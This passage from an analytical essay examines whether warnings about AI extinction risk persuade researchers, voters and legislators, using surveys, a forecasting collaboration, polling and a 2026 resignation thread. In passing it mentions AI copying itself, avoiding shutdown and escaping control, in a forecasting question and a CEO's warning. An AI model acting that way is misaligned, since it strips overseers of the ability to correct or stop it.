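Field's own survey included a better test of persuasion. He randomly assigned experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

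Readers' concern rose slightly after they read the texts, but the change was not statistically significant. They found Russell's text the most convincing, though it did not clearly change their views more than the others did. Some of their criticisms had also appeared in Gates and Burns's study. One expert complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to forecasting the future by extending a line on a graph.

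Field's data can't establish his suggestion that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Policy professionals in the op-ed experiment shifted by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, and Field could easily have missed an effect of that size with groups this small. His result makes dramatic changes of opinion unlikely but is consistent with a modest effect.

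### What AI researchers believe

Many researchers already take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. While 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

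*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered one version of the question, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. A newspaper could accurately report either number, but the two would give readers quite different impressions.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey by Grace and colleagues may have been biased towards an alarmist view. They had found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring but can't rule out that worried people within each group were keener to answer. A more practical problem is that the answers date from October 2023, before most of the systems people now use. They are still the standard reference, and *Large language models put existential risk from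 artificial intelligence at 10%* used them as its comparison in November 2026.

In the newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that AI researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests. They also found that researchers and the public ranked AI's risks in surprisingly similar ways.

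The question measures salience, so the result does not show that 97% of AI researchers dismiss existential risk. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction might still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. For a campaigner who wants researchers to change what they work on, the 3% may be the more important number.

Field's much smaller survey shows that researchers can hold both attitudes. Of his 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. A campaigner could therefore persuade many people that the subject deserves attention, even if they would reject a high estimate of the danger.

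### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

If researchers doubt AI risk because they haven't met the arguments, better explanations might persuade them. If they know the arguments and find them weak, explaining again will achieve little. Field asked about four terms from AI safety:

| Term | What it means | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
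| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what a wiser humanity would want | 8% | 77% |

The abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Familiarity among AI researchers may be lower than these figures suggest. About 90% of the people Field contacted did not respond, and those interested in safety were probably more likely to reply. He also recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through an AI safety fellowship.

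However, researchers can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term describes. Researchers also have gaps in their knowledge of their own subject, as 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine-learning theory.

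Experts who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, are both worried and familiar with the terms. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion even if it were the cause.

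People who know the arguments well also disagree a great deal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the disagreements into those about definitions, facts, causes and moral premises. A clearer explanation can fix a misunderstanding about definitions, but it won't settle whether a capable AI system would seek power.

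### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tested how far discussion could reduce this disagreement. It had already tried once, in its 2022 tournament, which McCluskey entered. AI experts there gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction due to AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

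One reasonable explanation, raised by critics such as the blogger Scott Alexander, was that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had to discuss AI alongside a dozen other questions. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics took part, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative attitude. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

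The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Before the project began, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Most sceptics also attended three sessions with outside experts on AI risk. Newspaper readers and forum users can't be expected to give an opponent nearly this much attention.

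Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted only extinction, or an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive would not qualify.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
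| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Almost all of the convergence came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. The debate did not cause most of this change. Three of the six said that governments and the public were responding to AI better than they had expected after the release of GPT-4. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, one cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo.

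Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the remaining gap, since participants could summarise the other side's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* did notice that the sceptics' summary omitted the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group thought of what had happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

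The sceptics and the concerned group agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

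### What might change an informed mind

The discussions barely moved the sceptics, but the institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and they had already spent months on the question. A researcher who has never considered AI risk may be much easier to persuade. At the Harvard event, the listeners who knew least about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates.

This failure to converge also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, but they often better understood when each theory held.

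One forum commenter concluded more harshly that if an argument can't persuade smart people with a good record of prediction, it probably isn't good enough. That deserves some weight, but most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and they have no comparable record on AI in 2100. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

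The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, while the concerned group would be reassured if there were none by then. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

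Events have changed researchers' expectations before. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, but by October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047. No text in these studies had nearly as clear an effect, although expecting powerful AI sooner is not the same as expecting a catastrophe.

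Participants on both sides also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because, if someone whose reasoning they trust changed their mind, it would suggest that new information had come to light. If so, a campaigner might do better to show a convincing demonstration to a few researchers whom sceptics already respect than to post another long argument for everyone.

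## How a post becomes national news

Arguments that start among specialists usually reach voters through intermediaries, since few voters will ever read LessWrong or know which researchers the sceptics respect. A specialist writes for other specialists, a post or report spreads the argument further, newspapers and broadcasters cover it, and reporters ask politicians about it. At each step, someone new decides whether to pass the argument on and how much of it to keep.

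Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making his case online, including on forums, for about two decades when, in March 2023, Time published his call to shut down large AI projects worldwide. The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary about it at a televised briefing and cited its warning that everyone on Earth would die.

*AI 2027* reached Vice-President JD Vance before an 80,000 Hours video dramatised the scenario for millions of people on YouTube. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had tried the year-by-year format in a 2021 LessWrong post. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published the full report, and he discussed it on a podcast with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist. When Douthat interviewed Vance in May, Vance said he had read the report. Asked about a pause in AI development, he said he did not know whether the United States could take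 one, because China might not.

Doocy's question doesn't show that anyone in the White House had read Yudkowsky's article, but Vance's answer shows that he had read the report. Neither shows whether public opinion changed.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces parts of the thread. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote in a later post that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

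Hardly anyone outside AI safety had heard of Jacob Coxon. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), a profile on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes a former colleague who told the Wall Street Journal that he was a "normal researcher". He had first come across the argument at school, in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the danger of a rogue AI. About a decade later, he started a chain that carried the argument to many more people.

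Coxon's colleagues made the story harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the reply by the next morning. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Within two days, Zeteo had listed nine experts giving similar warnings, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

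Hubinger's reply also changed a little as others reported it. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic has no plan yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote in Fortune that the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A software blogger, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported Hubinger as saying that the company is trying its best but has no plan "clearly on track". If the blogger's version is accurate, the news reports lost the distinction between having no plan and having no plan that is clearly working.

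*The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Coxon began a media tour on the day he posted his thread. Paddo wrote that critics had found a Wall Street Journal exclusive quoting Coxon that was published 18 minutes before the thread. Whether or not they are right, the thread's spread on X and the press coverage overlapped. Within two days, the story led news sites and cable programmes, and the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

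Politicians responded almost as quickly. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had asked for an international treaty. Lichtenberg thought this response was faster and more bipartisan than any response to the earlier warnings. But some of this activity had started before the thread, as Senator Bernie Sanders had already been working on a bill to pause AI development.

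On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Broadcasters picked out different parts of the essay. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) led with the need to give safety measures time to catch up. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlighted Amodei's warning that large groups of AI agents might escape control and seize the internet, possibly within six months. In an interview with CBS, reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the speed of progress a "warning sign". Around the same time Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares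 to the public in 2026, because of concerns about AI safety.

The thread may well have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, which followed four days later, but the idea of deliberately pacing AI development was circulating inside Anthropic well before Coxon left. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for doing so.

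### Why this warning spread

People had heard most of it before. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and he has since won a Nobel prize. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 after disputes over safety. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI the same month, complained that its safety culture had given way to shiny products, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril. Lichtenberg compared the views of three resignation posts on X:

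| Person and date of resignation | Views of the post |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

By 13 September, paddo reported 169 million views for Coxon's first post. View counts include repeat views, and this one covers only that post, not the whole thread. Zeteo reported on 10 September that the post that said AI could kill everyone had 24.1 million views, less than a quarter of what Fortune reported for the first post that day. Many people probably saw the resignation on X and learned about the extinction claim from the news, if at all.

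Coxon was less senior than Leike and far less famous than Hinton, so the messenger's rank can't explain the difference. Garfinkle reports several other theories from her colleagues at Fortune. The Hugging Face incident had recently given people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Many Americans were also worried about their jobs and about the electricity data centres use.

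Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar case in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). He compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground, which he says had since been dried out by the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. He adds that fear sells, which is probably true, but fear alone doesn't explain why September was different, because Sharma's warning seven months earlier was also frightening and got very little attention.

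Paddo instead thinks the thread spread because people still employed at the companies confirmed it. An endorsement from the head of alignment science makes a resignation look more like a disclosure than one person's claim. Hubinger replied within hours, which fits this explanation. But people are also more likely to reply to a post that is already spreading, and nobody has published an hour-by-hour count that would show whether the replies or the spread came first.

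Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone on the planet, and he blamed the technology industry for feeding journalists exaggerated claims. Coxon's posts were about what AI might do by the end of the decade, and he had written that this was not a marketing stunt. Bode's description fits the least careful coverage better than it fits Coxon's thread. He is right, though, that repeated shortening can make a forecast sound like a fact. For example, an editor who shortens "Researchers believe it could" to "It could" to save space in a headline changes the claim.

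### The polls before September

A rise in worry after 8 September means little without an earlier trend to compare it with. The best baseline comes from Pew Research Center, which asks Americans each year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. Pew's list of past results shows that the share who are more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It then barely changed during three years of open letters, resignations, books and videos, and was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% on 22–28 June 2026.

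Even the jump in 2023 has several possible causes. ChatGPT's first months of mass use, a well-known open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky's article in Time all came between those two surveys.

Answers to other questions changed more. Gallup (2026), published before the September warnings, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 2026 figure is well above 2025's but almost the same as 2023's, so the apparent trend in hostility to AI depends on the starting year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period.

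The polling company YouGov asks people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race, which is the polling question closest to Coxon's warning. On 3 April 2023, 19% of 20,810 American adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, the figures were 18% and 25% among 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 adults from 27 November to 3 December 2024, in which the two groups' combined share had fallen to 36%.

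The April 2023 figure is a poor baseline because YouGov took the poll five days after Time published Yudkowsky's article, while the pause letter was also in the news. The later decline could mean that the alarm wore off, as the effects of op-eds partly did within days, or it could come from differences between a quick one-question poll and a longer survey. If the decline was real, a high reading in September 2026 might not last either.

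### Whether opinion moved

This table puts the repeated questions side by side. Pew's and Gallup's figures stop before the warnings, so they serve only as a baseline.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early or mid-2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% | |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | | 31% | 39% | |
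| Quinnipiac University: more harm than good in my daily life | | | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, all adults | 46%, then 43% | 36% | | | |
| Same question, liberals | 42% | | | | 61% |
| Same question, conservatives | 45% | | | | 44% |

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as its March poll, came out on 30 September. It found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which the university called "little changed". The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change in the share expecting more harm was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, so a big jump is unlikely. The 11-point rise had come earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, without any single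 warning on the scale of Coxon's.

A single op-ed reaches too few people to move a national poll, but September's coverage was much larger. To raise a national figure by 5 points, the coverage would have had to change the minds of about 13 million American adults. If it had worked as well as the average op-ed in Coppock and colleagues' experiment, it would have needed to reach only a quarter of the country. It may well have reached that many people, so Quinnipiac's result is some evidence that it did not change what they expect from AI in their own lives.

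But a question about daily life is an odd test of a warning about extinction, because someone could read the thread, decide that AI might kill everyone by 2030, and still find it useful for everyday tasks. In September, Quinnipiac also asked about the threat to human survival, and 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. Its March report has no such question. It found that 80% were concerned about AI in general, but because the questions differed, the lower September figure doesn't show that concern fell.

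YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals' concern rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, while conservatives' barely moved. The two readings are more than three years apart, so they can't show what changed during one week in September. Conservatives' concern may also have fallen and recovered in between, since concern among all adults fell for a while.

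The partisan split seems to predate the thread. In a February–March 2026 YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the chance that any technology, not just AI, would end the human race. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey from 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The questions and pollsters differ, but the gap between the parties looks much the same as in Quinnipiac's poll.

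That last headline is also evidence that worry did increase, as is YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings. Given these and Quinnipiac's result, my best guess is that September's events made more people worry about the most serious dangers of AI but barely changed their expectations for everyday life. That would match the experiments with extinction headlines, which shifted views of extinction a little and views of other harms hardly at all.

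### Polls taken only once

Several other polls appeared in the same fortnight, and they recorded people's views at the time but not whether those views had changed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both came out on 16 September, and the Tribune reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people and wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

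Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll with similar findings. The "now" in that headline implies a change that a single poll can't show. Comparing polls that asked different questions is just as wrong. In June, 27% of voters told another pollster that extinction was likely, and in September 63% feared that AI could end humanity. The 36-point difference does not measure the effect of the thread, because "likely" is a much stronger word than "could".

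Question wording makes even YouGov's careful series hard to interpret, since being concerned about extinction isn't the same as expecting it. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. That figure is less striking beside the 70% who said the same of nuclear weapons, the 62% who said it of an act of God and the 25% who said it of an alien invasion.

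Polls can also help spread a story. Common Dreams paired its 63% figure with Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and testing. Coverage of the warnings had led to a poll about them, and coverage of the poll then repeated the senator's remarks.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a pollster had asked a perfect question about extinction on 7 September and again on 30 September, and had found a rise of ten points. One could write the result like this:

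rise = drift + thread + colleagues' replies + news coverage + Amodei's essay + other events + chance

Polls measure only the total. Repeated surveys from earlier in the year could help estimate drift, and the sample size shows how large the sampling error might be, but that still leaves five unknown terms and only one number to estimate them from. Anyone who wants to credit X, the Wall Street Journal or Amodei can match the total by assuming that the other terms are small.

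The terms also can't really be added together, because each depended on the others. If Lambert is right about the damp ground, the thread would have had little effect without the Hugging Face incident, and the incident would have had less effect without something like the thread to remind people of it. Removing either might have removed most of the rise. Each could then be credited with nearly all of it, and their shares would total almost 200%.

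Comparing people who saw the thread with people who didn't wouldn't solve this. Those who saw it were on X, followed accounts that discuss AI, and may already have been worried. Many of the others heard about it on television the next day, so they aren't an unexposed comparison group.

A survey already in progress on 8 September would do better, and would have had four days before Amodei's essay. But the interviews and headlines began on the first day, so it would still measure the combined effect of the thread and its coverage.

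The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to measure the combined effect of the autumn's events. It put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. A third round would show whether answers had changed more since the summer than they did between the first two rounds. A funder still couldn't use the results to decide whether to pay for threads, newspaper articles or chief executives' essays. That would require randomizing where or when a message appears, as King, Schneer and White did with small news outlets, and nobody can do that with a resignation.

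Campaigners can still learn from how Coxon prepared in September. He had interviews ready, and his former colleagues were willing to confirm what he said. Both plausibly helped, but campaigners who do the same may reach far fewer people. Sharma's resignation from the same company, seven months earlier, got about a hundredth as many views.

### Likely, but not a priority

The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among the two issues that mattered most to them. Even if everyone in the 6% was also in the 27%, more than three-quarters of those who thought extinction likely did not put AI among their top two issues.

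A voter can reasonably hold both views, though perhaps some respondents didn't mean "likely" very seriously. The poll was about issues, and a voter may think politicians can do something about rent but not about superintelligence. Someone who expects the danger in forty years can also sensibly vote on this year's prices. Others may see no difference between the candidates on AI. All of these voters already believe AI is dangerous, so another article about the danger would do little to change how they vote.

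In a discussion of the poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the issue more important to the public and worried that it would take a crisis. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared it to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court did it. On this view, a belief can go years without affecting votes and then suddenly start to affect them. The comparison has a weakness, because the end of *Roe* changed the law for millions of women at once, while Coxon's thread left people's jobs, bills and chatbots unchanged.

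Polls on priorities that autumn fit that difference, since the economy still ranked well ahead of AI shortly before the November midterms. AI may have risen from its very low position in June without coming near the top.

Public support for action on AI already had little room to grow. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders. A legislator who compares these results with The Argument's 6% can see that regulating AI would be popular, but that few voters are likely to punish a delay until next year.

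## What moves policymakers

Legislators hear from other people besides voters. An email from a think tank, a meeting with a campaigner or advice from an aide can put AI on a legislator's agenda well before the subject decides any election. These channels reach few people, which makes it easier to see who received a message, but not what they thought of it.

### An email to every state legislator

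Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether stories or facts were better at getting American state legislators to look into AI policy. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices nationwide.

Each office received one of six emails at random. Two gave expert information, meaning fairly neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. Two told a story, such as how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The last two were controls that only described the think tank and linked to its website. One email of each kind emphasised economic and international competition, and the other ethics. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

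Emails with expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and emails with stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

These percentages are relative to the control group, so they can make the effects sound larger than they are. If, hypothetically, 5% of control offices had responded, expert information would have raised the share to 6.4% and a story to 6.7%, a gain of 14 to 17 offices for every thousand emails. If 20% had responded, the gain would have been 56 to 68 offices. Either gain would be worth the effort of sending the emails, but in the first case more than nine in ten offices would still not have responded.

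In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff called stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information. Their measurements don't establish this, because people can click on a link without agreeing with what it leads to. A legislator might open a fact sheet to prepare an argument against it, and an aide might open it without telling the legislator. The experiment did not track the offices' later votes or bills. The control email offered only the think tank's website, so some of the increase may have occurred because a story about a wrongful arrest is more interesting than a page about an organisation.

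Still, these were real emails that recipients could delete, unlike the op-eds that policy professionals had agreed to read for a survey. The results show that an email's content affects whether an office looks further, and that technical detail has no special advantage with legislators. The stories were about competition with China and present harms, so the results don't show how legislators would respond to a warning about extinction. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT.

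### Whether Congress follows the public

Campaigners who address the public often hope that politicians will notice. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) looked for signs of this on Twitter between January 2017 and December 2019. He collected 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keywords to identify which discussed innovation, ethics or international competition.

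Interest in AI was growing in these years, and any two growing series tend to look related, so Schiff used a model that allows for each series' own trend and recent past. In that model, weeks with unusually many public posts were also weeks with unusually many posts from Congress. A rise of one standard deviation in public posts went with about 1.5 extra posts from Congress, on top of its usual 6.66 a week.

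The table shows how much one group's output changed, relative to its usual weekly level, when another group's output rose by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Subject of the posts or articles | Congress, when the public posted more | Congress, when the New York Times published more | The public, when Congress posted more |
|---|---|---|---|
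| AI in general | +22.4%* | +13.1%* | +2.4%* |
| Innovation | +20.2%* | +18.0%* | +1.7%* |
| Ethics | +13.1% | +13.6% | +2.8% |
| International competition | +3.7% | +3.7% | +1.4% |

Two things that happen in the same week could have happened in either order, so Schiff ran a second model that used the previous two weeks to predict the current one and included all three groups at once. Public posts helped predict Congress's later attention to AI and explained 9–10% of its variation, but posts from Congress did not help predict the public's attention.

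Even this doesn't show that the public influenced Congress. When something happens in AI, enthusiasts can post about it within minutes, whereas a congressional office may take a week to approve a statement. The public would then seem to lead Congress even if both were only reacting to the same news. Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out such events. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and they were much keener on innovation than on ethics.

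The ethics row matters most to anyone who wants to warn people about AI, because Schiff's ethics category included safety. The estimate of 13.1% is not small, but it is too uncertain to rule out zero. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, while its share of public posts rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Public posts about ethics under that hashtag probably didn't cause Congress's growing interest in it.

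### How ControlAI got its meetings

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how ControlAI, which had no contacts in Parliament, approached British politicians directly. García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to others without an introduction, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She followed up relentlessly when they didn't reply, and says that nobody got angry and some thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleague she should see next.

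Parliamentarians had a practical reason to accept briefings. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and members of the House of Lords may have none. About 80–85% of the politicians García Martínez met knew AI mostly from occasionally using a chatbot, and several said they usually heard about AI from technology companies. A 45-minute briefing let them ask basic questions.

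She began by showing them a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then the list of people who had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies. She reasoned that a campaigner who claims that AI could kill everyone has to prove it on the spot, but listeners who see famous names want to know why those people are worried. She could then explain that developers train AI systems rather than programming them line by line, and don't fully understand the result. She argued for regulation by comparing AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before anyone uses them.

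She also brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, conducted with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Parliamentarians often asked to keep the articles. A news story can therefore influence a politician who never saw it in the newspaper, an effect that readership figures don't measure.

The objections she heard were rarely technical. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian was confident that if a company developed a dangerous system, its board would stop it. Others suspected that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She answered by pointing to scientists and former employees who had given up money to speak out.

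After the briefing, parliamentarians were asked to support ControlAI's campaign statement. García Martínez thought their response to this request was a better test than their comments in the meeting, because parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that she has wasted their time. The number of supporters grew as follows.

| Date | Meetings so far | Supporters | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
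| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians, plus eight meetings with staff only | | about 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians | over 100 | |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 | 125 | 48.5% |

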